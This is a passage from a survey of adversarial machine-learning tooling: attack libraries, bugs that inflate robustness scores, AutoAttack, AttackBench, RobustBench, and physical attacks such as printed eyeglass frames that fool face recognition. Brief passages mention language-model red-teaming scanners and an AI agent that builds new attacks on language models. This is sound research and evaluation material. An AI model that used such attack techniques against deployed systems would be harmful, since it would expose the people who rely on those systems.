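Wrappers also save the library's own programmers a lot of work. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes 18 evasion attacks and support for ten machine-learning frameworks, the software packages people use to build models. Programmers would have to write 180 programs to implement every attack separately for every framework, but with wrappers they need only 18 attacks and ten wrappers. The real saving is smaller, since many of the attacks need gradients, which some models, such as decision trees, don't have.

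### AdversariaLib and CleverHans

Corona, Biggio and Maiorca (2016) presented *AdversariaLib*, which they called the first open-source library for testing machine learning against targeted attacks. Their paper appeared in November 2016, two months after the first release of CleverHans, but it cites nothing later than 2014, so the library is probably older. The three worked at the University of Cagliari and had spam, intrusion and malware detectors in mind. They wanted developers to simulate attacks before real attackers tried them.

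AdversariaLib had only one attack, the gradient-based evasion method that Biggio's group had published in 2013. The user wrote a settings file, and the library split the data, trained the classifiers, attacked them and saved the results. It could also train a surrogate on the target's labels and attack that instead. In the demonstration, it altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labeled it a 7, although the result didn't look like a 7. Corona and colleagues hoped that users would add poisoning attacks and defenses. Biggio's group later worked on a larger library for more than five years before making it public in August 2019, according to *secml* (2019).

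CleverHans reached far more people. It is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from the people watching. Goodfellow and Nicolas Papernot, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, led the project. The first public version, in September 2016, contained the fast gradient sign method and a tutorial on attacking and defending an MNIST classifier, according to CleverHans' *Releases*. Version 2.0.0, in August 2017, added the Carlini-Wagner attack and starter files for that year's NIPS competition.

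A small group did most of the programming for CleverHans. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists 130 people who contributed code, but Goodfellow and Papernot made half of the 2,476 recorded changes. A laboratory at the University of Toronto has since taken over the library. Version 4.0.0, from 2021, is still the latest, and the index shows no changes in the most recent year it covers, although the project's introductory page describes the library as "under continual development".

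### What the CleverHans report told researchers to do

In the 2018 report on CleverHans 2.1.0, Papernot and colleagues asked everyone to use the same reference code, so that scores would be comparable, and to state the version number, the attack and all its settings. They also wrote that researchers who used the library "can be assured" that high accuracy meant a robust model.

That promise was too strong, because reference code guards against only one cause of a misleading score, a badly programmed attack. It doesn't help if the attack is the wrong one for the defense. Even a correct implementation of the fast gradient sign method would still have given defensive distillation a high score.

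The report's example made this worse. To show how to word a result, Papernot and colleagues imagined a model that keeps 97.9% accuracy against the fast gradient sign method with a budget of 0.3. That method is the weakest of the main white-box attacks because it takes only one step. Two years after Carlini and colleagues published their guidelines on testing, the instructions for version 4.0.0 repeated the example with the same attack and a score of 71.3%. A newcomer who followed the library's example would have produced a result that did not meet those guidelines.

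The library itself offered much better tests. Its report, whose many authors included Carlini, documents eleven attacks, including PGD, the Carlini-Wagner attack and SPSA, which estimates gradients by trying small random changes and so still works when a defense hides the real ones. But under the 2019 guidelines, researchers should test a defense with an attack designed for it, and a library can supply only the components of such an attack.

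The report also documents only one defense, adversarial training, which Papernot and colleagues chose because they considered it the most successful defense available at the time. The emphasis on attacks suited a tool for measuring robustness, but it also made CleverHans much more useful for attacking a model than for protecting one.

Papernot and colleagues advised researchers to use the same version of the CleverHans library when comparing a new result with an old one. Version 3.0.0 then made many of the attacks stronger, and its release notes warned against comparing its results with those from the older version. Researchers could either keep the older version and compare scores fairly using weaker attacks, or switch to the better test and rerun the older defenses.

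### Foolbox and ART

Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017), of the University of Tübingen, complained that code for most attacks was either unavailable or worked in only one framework. CleverHans then supported only TensorFlow. The researchers released *Foolbox*, a library that worked with six frameworks and included more than 15 attacks.

They also measured robustness differently. CleverHans users typically set a budget and counted how many images the model still got right. Foolbox looks for the smallest change that fools the model on each image and averages the results:

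R = average over images x of ρ(x), where ρ(x) = min ‖δ‖ such that x + δ fools the model

Nobody can compute the smallest change that fools a large network, so Rauber and colleagues advised running as many attacks as possible and keeping the smallest change found. Foolbox makes this easier by searching for the best step size automatically. If three attacks fool the model on an image with changes of size 1.9, 1.2 and 1.5, the user records 1.2. The recorded figure can still be too high, because all the attacks may miss a smaller change.

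Foolbox let users combine the predictions of one model with the gradients of another. This is close to the BPDA technique that Athalye and colleagues used to break defenses in 2018, so a user who knew which model to take gradients from could build an adaptive attack from Foolbox's parts.

IBM released ART in April 2018 for both researchers and companies. It began with evasion attacks on image classifiers that used deep learning, and it expanded quickly. A presentation that IBM's developers gave to LF AI (2020), the Linux Foundation's AI branch, traces the steps:

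- August 2018: poisoning attacks.
- September 2019: models other than neural networks, and data other than images.
- January 2020: attacks that copy a model.
- June 2020: object detectors, and attacks that recover private information about the training data.
- September 2020: speech recognition.

By October 2020, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) had 34 attacks, including 21 evasion attacks. Customers' needs help explain its direction. IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox One Year Later with v1.4* points out that much of the data in companies is in tables, and version 1.0 aimed to let companies test models that use this kind of data. IBM gave the library to the Linux Foundation in 2020.

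ART also collected defenses, but inclusion in the library did not mean that a defense worked. Version 1.0 included thermometer encoding, total variance minimization and PixelDefend, all of which Athalye and colleagues had broken the year before. Researchers could use them as baselines or for practice, but a company looking for protection could easily choose one by mistake.

Catal and Günther (2024), in *AdvSecureNet*, compared six older libraries when they introduced their own. These are their figures for June 2024:

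| Library | Attacks | Defenses | Contributors | GitHub stars | Citations | Last contribution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CleverHans | 8 | 1 | 110 | 6,100 | 400 | 2023 |
| Foolbox | 31 | None | 32 | 2,700 | 677 | 2024 |
| ART | 60 | 37 | 105 | 4,600 | 571 | 2024 |
| AdverTorch | 17 | 3 | 17 | 1,300 | 222 | 2022 |
| Ares (unrelated to Ahmed and colleagues' *Ares*) | 28 | 3 | 6 | 468 | 291 | 2023 |
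| SecML | 39, from CleverHans and Foolbox | None | 8 | 138 | 14 | 2024 |

Catal and Günther considered only ART to be actively maintained, although Foolbox and SecML had also received contributions that year. Their own library had two stars and one contributor, so they had a reason to stress that others were neglected. Later records support their view of ART, which had 67 releases and about 6,000 stars by mid-2026, according to releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. ART's breadth makes it slower. In Catal and Günther's tests, a 20-step PGD attack on the CIFAR-10 training images took 11 minutes with ART and three to four minutes with each of the five other libraries.

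An attack library needs regular work just to keep its existing attacks running. CleverHans had eleven attacks in 2018 and eight in 2024. Its developers had stopped supporting TensorFlow 1 and had to rewrite the attacks for newer frameworks, though the old code is still available in a separate folder. Version 1.20.0 of ART also dropped TensorFlow 1, as well as another framework, MXNet, and any attacks that worked only in those two, according to NewReleases' *ART 1.20.0*.

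### Tools for text, malware and language models

Some early tools had nothing to do with images. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) lists two packages besides CleverHans and AdversariaLib: textfool, which tries to mislead text classifiers by replacing words with synonyms, and ALFASVMLib, which attacks support vector machines by changing labels in their training data.

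TextAttack, which researchers at the University of Virginia released in 2020, provided a library for attacks on text models comparable to Foolbox. Words can't be changed by small numerical amounts as pixels can, so TextAttack divides an attack into four parts: a goal, a way of changing the text, constraints that keep the meaning and grammar intact, and a search method for choosing which changes to try. Users can combine parts from different published attacks.

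Other tools are more specialized. An extension of SecML alters Windows malware in ways that keep the program working, which limiting the norm of the changes can't guarantee. TransferAttack collects more than 100 transfer attacks on image classifiers, many of which the general libraries never included.

The newest libraries test language models. Leon Derczynski created garak, a vulnerability scanner that NVIDIA now supports. It sends a model many prompts designed to cause particular failures and automatically checks the replies. Microsoft's security testers released PyRIT in 2024 to automate parts of their own work, including attacks that take several turns of conversation. Both tools need a way to decide whether a reply is harmful, which is much harder to automate than checking whether a label has changed. They don't need gradients or a perturbation budget.

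### Did libraries speed up the field?

Libraries must have saved some people time. The Carlini-Wagner attack involves a change of variables, an optimizer and a binary search, and someone programming it from the paper could easily spend days fixing mistakes. CleverHans also gave entrants to the 2017 NIPS competition working code to start from. It is much harder to say how many papers would have come later, or not at all, without the libraries.

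Citations show wide but far from universal use. The six libraries in Catal and Günther's comparison had 2,175 citations between them. Carlini's list of papers on adversarial examples probably had around 10,000 entries by then. If every citation came from a different paper on the list, about one paper in five would have cited a library. The true share is lower because some papers cite several libraries and others aren't on the list. But people use software without citing it, so the share that used a library could be higher.

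Which library was most popular also depends on the measure. CleverHans had the most stars and Foolbox the most citations. Stars are a weak measure because giving one takes a single click, and CleverHans had a head start and famous authors. Download counts are also weak because they include automatic installations by servers that test other software. IBM reported more than 1,000 downloads of ART a week in 2020, and Ecosyste.ms gives 1,707 a month for CleverHans. The developers of *secml* claimed more than 700 users within months of its release, but they based this on download statistics, which don't distinguish 700 people from a few machines that often reinstall the package.

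Some attacks were slow to reach CleverHans, which suggests that libraries did not set the pace of research. CleverHans took a year, from August 2016 to August 2017, to include the Carlini-Wagner attack in a numbered release. It took about as long to include the saliency-map attack, which changes the few pixels that do most to produce a chosen label. SPSA took only four months in 2018. Users willing to install unfinished versions may have had these attacks sooner. But a year was a long time in this field, and anyone who didn't want to wait for the Carlini-Wagner attack could use the code that Carlini and Wagner had released themselves.

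Some of the delays were shorter because the inventors added their attacks to the libraries themselves. Jonathan Uesato, who led the paper that introduced SPSA as an attack, also contributed to CleverHans. Foolbox's makers invented the Boundary Attack, which needs only a model's labels, and published the reference version in their library. In such cases the library helped distribute an attack that its inventors would probably have released anyway.

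The main attacks came before the libraries or developed independently of them. Szegedy and colleagues, Goodfellow and colleagues, and Carlini and Wagner published theirs before CleverHans existed, and Mądry and colleagues released their own code with PGD. The number of papers on Carlini's list kept growing after CleverHans stopped changing much. This suggests that the field didn't depend on one library's upkeep, though the libraries may still have contributed to the growth, since old code may still run and users could move to ART.

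The spread of deep learning is a strong rival explanation for the growth of attack research. *Machine Learning in Python* (Raschka, Patterson and Nolet, 2020) describes how better hardware and easier software made deep learning more accessible. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch calculate gradients automatically, so a programmer can write the fast gradient sign method in a few lines without an attack library. Free datasets and pretrained models also helped. All of these became common in the same years as the attack libraries, and they brought many people who never used such a library into machine learning.

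The *Claudini* experiments on language models are the closest thing to a controlled test of whether attack libraries help. An AI agent did far better when it started with the full collection of earlier attacks than when it started with one attack and an internet connection. But this was one comparison, and the agent's task was to invent better attacks by combining old ones, which is where a collection should be most useful.

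Open-source attack libraries probably made routine testing easier and helped newcomers get started, but there is no good estimate of how much they sped up the field. To measure their effect on human researchers' work, someone would have to compare similar attacks that did and didn't get into a library, and check whether later papers used the included ones more. Even then, the results could mislead, because developers tend to include attacks that are already popular.

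### Did they keep researchers on images and norms?

The libraries made some kinds of research easier than others. CleverHans' tutorials used MNIST and CIFAR-10, Foolbox measured changes with norms, and ART began with image classifiers. Raschka and colleagues compared five libraries in early 2020 and listed 34 evasion attacks. Only four, all from 2016 or earlier, were in every library: the fast gradient sign method, the saliency-map attack, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear and moves toward the nearest boundary. The list has some errors, such as leaving out an attack that was announced in CleverHans' release notes, but it gives a fair idea of which attacks researchers could find in any of the libraries.

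Work by Ahmed and colleagues illustrates the pull toward standard attacks. They criticized library-based tests because the choice of attack algorithm limits the threat model, and because the attacker and defender never react to each other. They also argued that companies took little interest in attackers with full access to a model. So they built a framework in which the two sides take turns and can learn from experience. But in their first experiment, the attacker had full access to the gradients and used PGD from ART, with the usual budget for CIFAR-10, while the defender just picked one of several models at random for each query. The framework could do more, and they planned black-box tests, but they started with the familiar setup because it was easiest.

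The libraries can't have started this focus, though. The small-perturbation problem dates from 2013, and CleverHans came out in 2016 with an attack that people already used. Researchers also had reasons unrelated to software for preferring images, such as the fact that an image's label stayed correct after small changes.

Tools for other kinds of data and attacks did little to change researchers' interests. AdversariaLib came from work on spam and malware, and by 2017 researchers could download code for attacking text classifiers and poisoning training data, but images still dominated the research. ART has offered poisoning attacks since its first year, but more than half of its attacks in 2020 were evasion attacks, probably because its developers had far more published evasion attacks to choose from.

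The libraries also probably did not discourage researchers from designing their own attacks. Adaptive attacks became standard in defense papers between 2017 and 2020, as the libraries spread. Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defenses, most of them from papers that had seriously attempted an adaptive attack. Those attempts failed because the attacks were badly designed, so the habit of running standard code can explain at most a few of the thirteen failures. By 2019, ART included a tool for averaging gradients over random transformations, which attackers need against randomized defenses.

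When researchers moved to new subjects, they often reused existing attacks. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024) surveys attacks on agents that learn by trial and error, such as programs that play video games. Early demonstrations of such attacks, in 2017, used methods from image classification, and one of the researchers involved, Vahid Behzadan, also contributed to CleverHans. Shared code may have made it easier to apply these methods to agents. It may also have encouraged researchers to attack what the agent sees before they studied attacks on its surroundings, which have no counterpart in image classification.

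Research on attacking text classifiers began before open-source libraries supported it. Kumar and Mehta cited a paper on fooling text classifiers in 2017, three years before TextAttack appeared, and in late 2020 ART's developers still listed text among their plans for the following year.

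## Implementation errors, standard attack suites and leaderboards

A robustness score depends on the program that runs the attack as well as on the model. A bug or a badly chosen setting in that program makes the attack succeed less often, so the model looks more robust than it is. Researchers often find bugs because their results are worse than expected. But a bug in an attack makes a new defense look better, so the defense's developers have little reason to look for one.

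Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, found such a bug in the PGD attack of four popular libraries (CleverHans, ART, Foolbox and Torchattacks). PGD changes an image in many small steps. For example, the model might misclassify the image after step 6 but classify it correctly after step 10, the last one. The attack has succeeded, since an attacker could use the image from step 6. But the libraries returned the image from the last step, so the test recorded a failure.

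The bug's effect depends on the model. In tests of k-Winners-Take-All, a defense whose predictions shift abruptly when the image changes slightly, PGD found a successful adversarial example and then discarded it for 23% of the images. This never happened in tests of an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one. The bug probably did the most harm where gradients were erratic and defenses were already hard to test. Pintor and colleagues thought that researchers should retest every defense that had been evaluated with these versions of PGD.

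### Six checks for a failing attack

Pintor and colleagues designed six automatic checks, one for this bug and five for other ways in which a gradient attack can fail.

| Problem | Sign that the check looks for | Repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is no usable gradient. | The gradient is zero, or the software can't compute it. | Replace the step that causes the problem with a smooth approximation (BPDA). |
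| The gradient is too noisy to follow. | The loss differs by 10% or more, on average, at 100 random points very close to the image. | Average over many random changes (EOT). |
| The attack discards a success. | An earlier step fooled the model, but the final image doesn't. | Return the best image found. |
| The attack stops too early. | In the last ten steps, the best loss still improved by at least 1% of its total range. | Take more steps or larger ones. |
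| The attack targets the wrong model. | The image fools the surrogate but not the defended model. | Include the whole defense in the attack. |
| The attack gets stuck. | It fails even with no limit on the size of the change. | Change the loss. |

The last check works because an attacker with no limit on how much they can change the image could replace it with a picture of something else. The last two repairs are hard to automate because someone has to understand the defense well enough to design a better attack.

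The next table shows robust accuracy for seven defenses, first with an attack like the one in the original paper and then with the repaired attack. Pintor and colleagues used 100 images for each.

| Defense | Original attack | Repaired attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 67% | 9% |
| Random transformations of the image | 32% | 0% |
| Several networks trained to differ from one another | 48% | 0% |
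| A detector that measures how easily the label changes near the image | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression, with an added layer that distorts the gradient | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection, which adds a "reject" class for suspicious inputs | 75% | 3% |

Some of the fixes were trivial. The test of the differing networks had used only ten steps of PGD, and increasing this to 100 reduced their accuracy to zero.

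Pintor and colleagues chose six of the seven models because other researchers had already shown that the original tests were wrong. They also set the thresholds for the checks by looking at these same models. The results show that the checks detect known mistakes, but are weaker evidence of how often they would catch new ones. Deep Neural Rejection is better evidence because nobody had broken it before, although four of the people who broke it had helped to invent it.

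The checks also work outside image classification. On a neural network that detects Windows malware, they showed that for 12% of the files, an earlier attack had found a way to evade detection and then discarded it. An evaluation that passes all six checks still doesn't prove that a model is robust.

### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, tried to remove the need for expert judgment. They had noticed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 guidelines could get their evaluations wrong, and thought the reason was that every new defense required someone to tune the attacks. Their suite, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

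- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
- Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed in turn at the nine wrong labels that the model scores highest.
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that fools the model.
- Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 queries and searches at random, without gradients.

If any of the four fools the model on an image, the image counts as a failure for the model.

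Ordinary PGD needs a step size small enough not to overshoot but large enough to make progress. Auto-PGD starts with a step of twice the perturbation budget and checks its progress at set points, first after step 22 in a run of 100 and then more often. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, it continues from the best image found so far. Large early steps let it explore the whole region that the budget allows before smaller steps refine the result.

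Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 models. With the cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 models. Adjusting the step size automatically therefore usually worked better than trying several fixed ones.

The new loss deals with a different problem. Defensive distillation had hidden its gradients by making the logits, the network's raw scores, about 100 times larger. Croce and Hein wanted a loss that such scaling can't affect, and proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR:

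DLR(x, y) = −( z_y − max{zᵢ : i ≠ y} ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

Here z_y is the logit of the correct label, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. Suppose the three largest are 5, 3 and 1, and the first belongs to the correct label. The loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or −0.5. If a defense multiplies every logit by 100, the loss is −200/400, which is still −0.5. The loss rises above zero once a wrong label has the largest logit. The version in AutoAttack targets a chosen label and has a slightly different denominator.

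AutoAttack has internal settings, such as the number of steps, but Croce and Hein used the same ones for every dataset, model and norm. Someone testing a defense therefore has nothing to adjust and can't weaken the attack by accident.

They ran AutoAttack on 49 models from recent papers, not counting defenses that use randomness. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and for that one the two figures were within 0.03 points of each other. The score fell by more than 10 points for 13 models, and by more than 30 for eight of those. In the worst case, an MNIST model went from 64.25% to zero. Most of the others lost only a few points. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, went from 47.04% to 44.04%.

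The four attacks often failed on different models. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 0% against Auto-PGD with the DLR loss. The DLR attack was the most reliable and was never more than 12 percentage points worse than the best of the four.

Croce and Hein presented AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defenses and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack. Results from Pintor and colleagues support that caution. They tested seven defenses against AutoAttack's two versions of Auto-PGD, which use different loss functions. The better of the two reduced accuracy to 3% or less on four defenses, but left it at 12% for random transformations, 28% for k-Winners-Take-All and 51% for JPEG compression. They did not run AutoAttack's other two attacks, which might have done better.

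Other researchers have tried to automate more of the work. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) lets a program choose how to combine AutoAttack's parts. Pintor and colleagues describe Adaptive AutoAttack, which tries many losses and settings on each defense. It outperforms AutoAttack but takes much more computation.

### The same attack in different libraries

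In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) measured how much an attack's results depend on who programmed it. They collected 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks from six libraries and the inventors' own code, counting an implementation separately for each norm it supports. They tested all of these on five CIFAR-10 networks, and all but some of the weaker implementations on four ImageNet networks.

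Because some attacks do much more work per step than others, Cinà and colleagues allowed each attack 2,000 passes through the model per image, counting both forward passes, which give predictions, and backward passes, which give gradients. A wrapper around the model counts the passes. Once they run out, it returns only correct labels and zero gradients, so the attack can make no more progress. The wrapper also saves the best image found, which removes the effect of the last-step bug.

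To score an attack, Cinà and colleagues looked at how robust accuracy falls as the perturbation budget grows. A strong attack makes it fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. For comparison they built an imaginary best attack, a*, by taking the smallest successful change that any implementation found for each image. The score, which they call optimality, is

optimality(a) = ( ρε₀ − A(a) ) / ( ρε₀ − A(a*) )

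where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the smallest budget at which a* fools the model on every image, and A(a) is the area under attack a's curve up to ε₀. An attack that never succeeds leaves accuracy at ρ throughout, so its area is ρε₀ and its score is 0. An attack that matches a* everywhere scores 1, or 100%.

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on unaltered images, and a* lowers its accuracy linearly to zero as the budget rises to 10. The full rectangle has an area of 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the area under the curve for a* is 4.5. A weaker attack lowers accuracy linearly to 45% over the same range, so the area under its curve is 6.75. Its score is (9 − 6.75)/(9 − 4.5), or 50%. Cinà and colleagues ranked the attacks by their average score across the models.

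The best attack for each norm scored between 92.9% and 98.4% on CIFAR-10. None reached 100%, so even the best attacks missed some smaller changes that others found, which is a good reason to combine attacks. None of the top attacks used a fixed step size. But the score only measures how close an attack comes to the best known result, so it doesn't drop when every attack misses the smallest change for an image.

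Auto-PGD's results depended heavily on the implementation. On CIFAR-10 with an L1 budget, the inventors' code scored 90.9%, while the version in ART scored 26%. They differed in the number of random starting points, with one in the original and five in ART. The benchmark tries ten budgets in turn to find the smallest that works, and ART's extra starts used up the passes before the attack could reach the smaller budgets.

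This was a default setting poorly suited to the benchmark, not a mistake in the algorithm. A user with plenty of computing time might well get a stronger attack from five starts than from one. The scores were also closer for the L∞ norm, which most papers use, at 97.5% and 77.5%.

Reimplementations sometimes outperform an attack's original code. On ImageNet with an L∞ budget, the original version of Auto-PGD scored 39.1%, while the AdvLib library's version scored 97%. The original used the cross-entropy loss by default, and AdvLib used the DLR loss. Some implementations of FAB and the Carlini-Wagner attack also wasted part of their compute budget by calculating two gradients when one was enough.

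Cinà and colleagues report five programming errors but describe only three, all of which make the program crash:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes if any image in the set still has the correct label after the attack's first stage.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes when a label equals the number of classes.
- The L0 version of FMN, an attack that looks for the smallest successful change, crashes in Foolbox.

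The last-step bug and the difference in random starts are harder to notice than a crash because they produce a normal-looking score that is too favorable to the model.

Members of the AttackBench team invented the attacks that ranked first for L0 and L2, and two of them wrote AdvLib, a library that did well in the comparison. That doesn't make the rankings wrong, and others can check them because the benchmark is public. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers advise people to examine an attack's code carefully before relying on it. That is sensible, but many people use a library because they lack the time or expertise to examine the code themselves.

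### RobustBench's rules and scores

AutoAttack made it practical to test many defenses in the same way, and in 2020 Croce, Hein and others turned it into a public leaderboard, RobustBench. It ranks models by the share of images they still classify correctly under attack. Croce and colleagues accept only models that meet three conditions:

- Their gradients are not zero in general.
- They always give the same answer to the same input.
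- They don't run an optimization loop to make a prediction.

The conditions rule out most of the gradient-obscuring designs that Athalye and colleagues identified in 2018. Each of these defenses needs an attack designed for it, and nobody can standardize such attacks.

Entrants must also have a public paper and share the trained model. The organizers then run AutoAttack themselves. Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed model, and the leaderboard shows the lower score. An earlier site, RobustML, had relied entirely on such outside evaluations, but too few people submitted them.

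Croce and colleagues also built a check for a known sign of gradient masking into AutoAttack. If Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below what the gradient attacks reached, the leaderboard flags the model's score as unreliable. In 2021 the only flagged entry was k-Winners-Take-All. Its inventors had reported 52.4% accuracy under attack, but AutoAttack reduced it to 18.50%, and Square Attack run from 30 starting points reduced it to 7.40%.

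The first version of RobustBench listed 34 CIFAR-10 models under an L∞ budget of 8/255 and six under an L2 budget of 0.5. The top five in the L∞ table scored between 54.92% and 59.53%, and all used extra training data. A later copy of the table, in *Initial Query*, includes papers from 2022 and ranks the original leader 32nd, with its score unchanged. RobustBench now covers more than 120 models.

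This progress came more from additional data and better training than from new kinds of defense. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that the best models were still variants of adversarial training, with additions such as extra data, early stopping and averaging the network's weights. The 33rd model in the later table used a smaller network than the first leader and scored 58.50%, about one point lower. Its developers had added 100 million synthetic images to the 50,000 real ones in the CIFAR-10 training set.

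It is less clear whether the gains are shrinking. Under AutoAttack, the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues classifies 44.04% of images correctly, compared with 59.53% for the best model from 2019 and 66.56% for the best from 2021. The second gain is about half as large as the first, but two intervals are too few to establish a trend. The best model of 2021 still failed on a third of the images when they were altered in ways that are hard to see. In a 2025 keynote, Biggio said the field had made "still small progress after 20+ years" on norm-bounded problems, and linked this to the difficulty of reliable evaluation.

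Some of the scores may also be too high. Pintor and colleagues ran Auto-PGD on five models from RobustBench with no limit on the size of the change, and it failed on two to five of the ten images tried on each model. An attack that gets stuck like this might also miss changes within the benchmark's size limit. They did not find such changes, so their test does not show how far the scores would fall.

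### What a fixed test encourages and neglects

The argument for a fixed test is that it made progress measurable. When Croce and colleagues set up RobustBench, there were more than 2,000 papers on adversarial examples, and readers often could not tell which defenses worked. Croce and Hein showed how misleading the published numbers were by running AutoAttack on 25 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255. The five highest reported robust accuracies ranged from 58.6% to 68.7%, but four of those five models scored below 37% under AutoAttack, worse than the 2017 network of Mądry and colleagues. The other model, whose reported accuracy was 62.5%, became the first leader on RobustBench.

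The method that looked most promising in the papers would probably have been a bad choice. With the leaderboard, researchers could see that extra data helped and build on that. They could also download the leading models and load them with two lines of code. Many researchers have used these models to test new attacks, and AttackBench took several of its models from the leaderboard.

A standard test can also repeat the same mistake for every model. DEEPSEC, an earlier benchmark, ran 16 attacks on 13 defenses, but Carlini found errors in its code. It reported an average over attacks, as the NIPS 2017 competition had done, whereas RobustBench counts the worst result for each image.

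Researchers can also tune attacks and defenses to a fixed test. Before RobustBench, they often tried new attacks on the same two or three public models. On the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, the best attack is now only 0.03 points ahead of the second, which is 0.04 points ahead of the third. A new attack that gains a few hundredths of a point on that network may be no better on others, and Croce and colleagues recommend testing on many models. Defenses could also overfit, by resisting AutoAttack's four attacks and little else, which is partly why RobustBench asks for adaptive attacks.

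The leaderboard's entry rules affect which ideas get attention. They make scores more reliable, but they exclude any defense that uses randomness, however good, including randomized smoothing. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that randomness can improve robustness, and they planned to look for a standard way to test defenses that adapt while making predictions.

The ranking also leaves out most other properties of a model. Croce and colleagues measured several of these in the robust models they had collected. The average calibration error, which measures the gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, was 21% for the robust models and 4% for an ordinary one, because most robust models were far less confident than they should have been. A standard correction removed much of this error. Robustness also varied a lot between classes and was especially low for images of deer. The robust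 models were worse at detecting images unlike their training data, but models that did better under attack also tended to do better on blurred or noisy images.

The biggest omission is other kinds of attack. Most CIFAR-10 entries are evaluated at a single budget in a single norm. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) calls this "single-norm tunnel vision" and cites MultiRobustBench, a 2023 benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing. Talluri's tests on leading RobustBench models found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several kinds of change to the input.

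These results limit what a buyer or regulator can conclude from the L∞ scores, though they don't make the scores wrong. Croce and colleagues planned leaderboards for other kinds of change, and have added one for common image corruptions such as noise and blur. A leaderboard for every plausible attack would take far more resources to run, and people would have to agree on which attacks to include.

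Talluri's program, AUTO-ART, is meant to make broader testing more practical. It has more than 50 attacks and begins by measuring how well a network separates the classes internally, which takes about a thirtieth of the time of a full attack. Talluri reports a Kendall's tau of at least 0.81 between the resulting ranking of models and AutoAttack's, which means that the two rankings put about nine in ten pairs of models in the same order. A second check tests for gradient masking and was right in 92% of the cases it flagged.

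That second figure doesn't measure how many cases of masking the check missed, which matters more to someone relying on it. The screening measure's inventors had also tried it only on convolutional networks, the older standard design for image classifiers. A measure that agrees with AutoAttack will tend to miss the same weaknesses that AutoAttack misses. Talluri cites a later attack that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

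## Attacks on physical objects and deployed systems

Attack libraries and leaderboards feed an altered image straight into a model. Attackers outside the laboratory usually have less control. Someone who wants to fool a face-recognition camera can change their own appearance but not the lighting or the camera, and someone who alters a malicious program has to keep it working. The model is also only one part of a product, and the other parts may undo or detect an attack.

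### Getting an alteration past a camera

In 2016, Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone and found that some still fooled a classifier. They took the photos close up and almost straight on. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes why an object in the street is harder to attack. The distance, angle and light keep changing. The attacker can alter a road sign but not the scenery behind it, whereas standard attacks change the whole picture. A camera may not pick up very faint changes, and a printer can't reproduce every color. A commercial product may also crop or resize the picture in ways the attacker doesn't know.

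In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues found that when they could change every pixel of a face in an image file, an average change of 1.7 per pixel fooled a face-recognition network every time. But printing and scanning a pattern introduced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times as much, which would obscure such a faint change. They therefore used a visible pattern instead and put it on eyeglass frames, which people expect to see on a face.

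### Eyeglass frames

The frames covered about 6.5% of the image. To choose their colors, Sharif and colleagues looked for a pattern r that solves this problem:

minimize Σ loss(x + r, l) + κ₁ TV(r) + κ₂ NPS(r)

The sum runs over a set of photos x of the wearer, and l is the person to impersonate, so the first term favors a single pattern that works on all the photos. Because glasses move on the face, the researchers also shifted and rotated the frames slightly at each step of the search. TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighboring pixels. Keeping it low gives smooth patches of color that a camera can record. NPS, the non-printability score, multiplies together each pixel's distances from 30 colors that the printer can produce, so it is zero for a pixel that matches any of them. The constants κ₁ and κ₂ weight the last two terms.

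Three of the researchers wore the frames, which cost about $0.22 each to print. They had full access to the two networks they attacked. One network had learned to recognize ten people and the other 143, and both groups included the three wearers.

When the goal was only to avoid recognition, the frames worked on at least 97% of photos in five of the six tests. In the sixth, they failed completely at first. That wearer was the only person with glasses in the network's training photos, and the researchers suspected that the network had learned to associate glasses with him. Larger frames worked on 80% of his photos.

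Impersonating a particular person was less reliable. Of six attempts with randomly chosen targets, two worked on every photo, two on about 88% and two on about 16%. A real system might reject a match unless the network's confidence is above a threshold. With that rule, the two best attempts still worked on every photo, the middle two fell to 75% and 48%, and the two weakest never worked.

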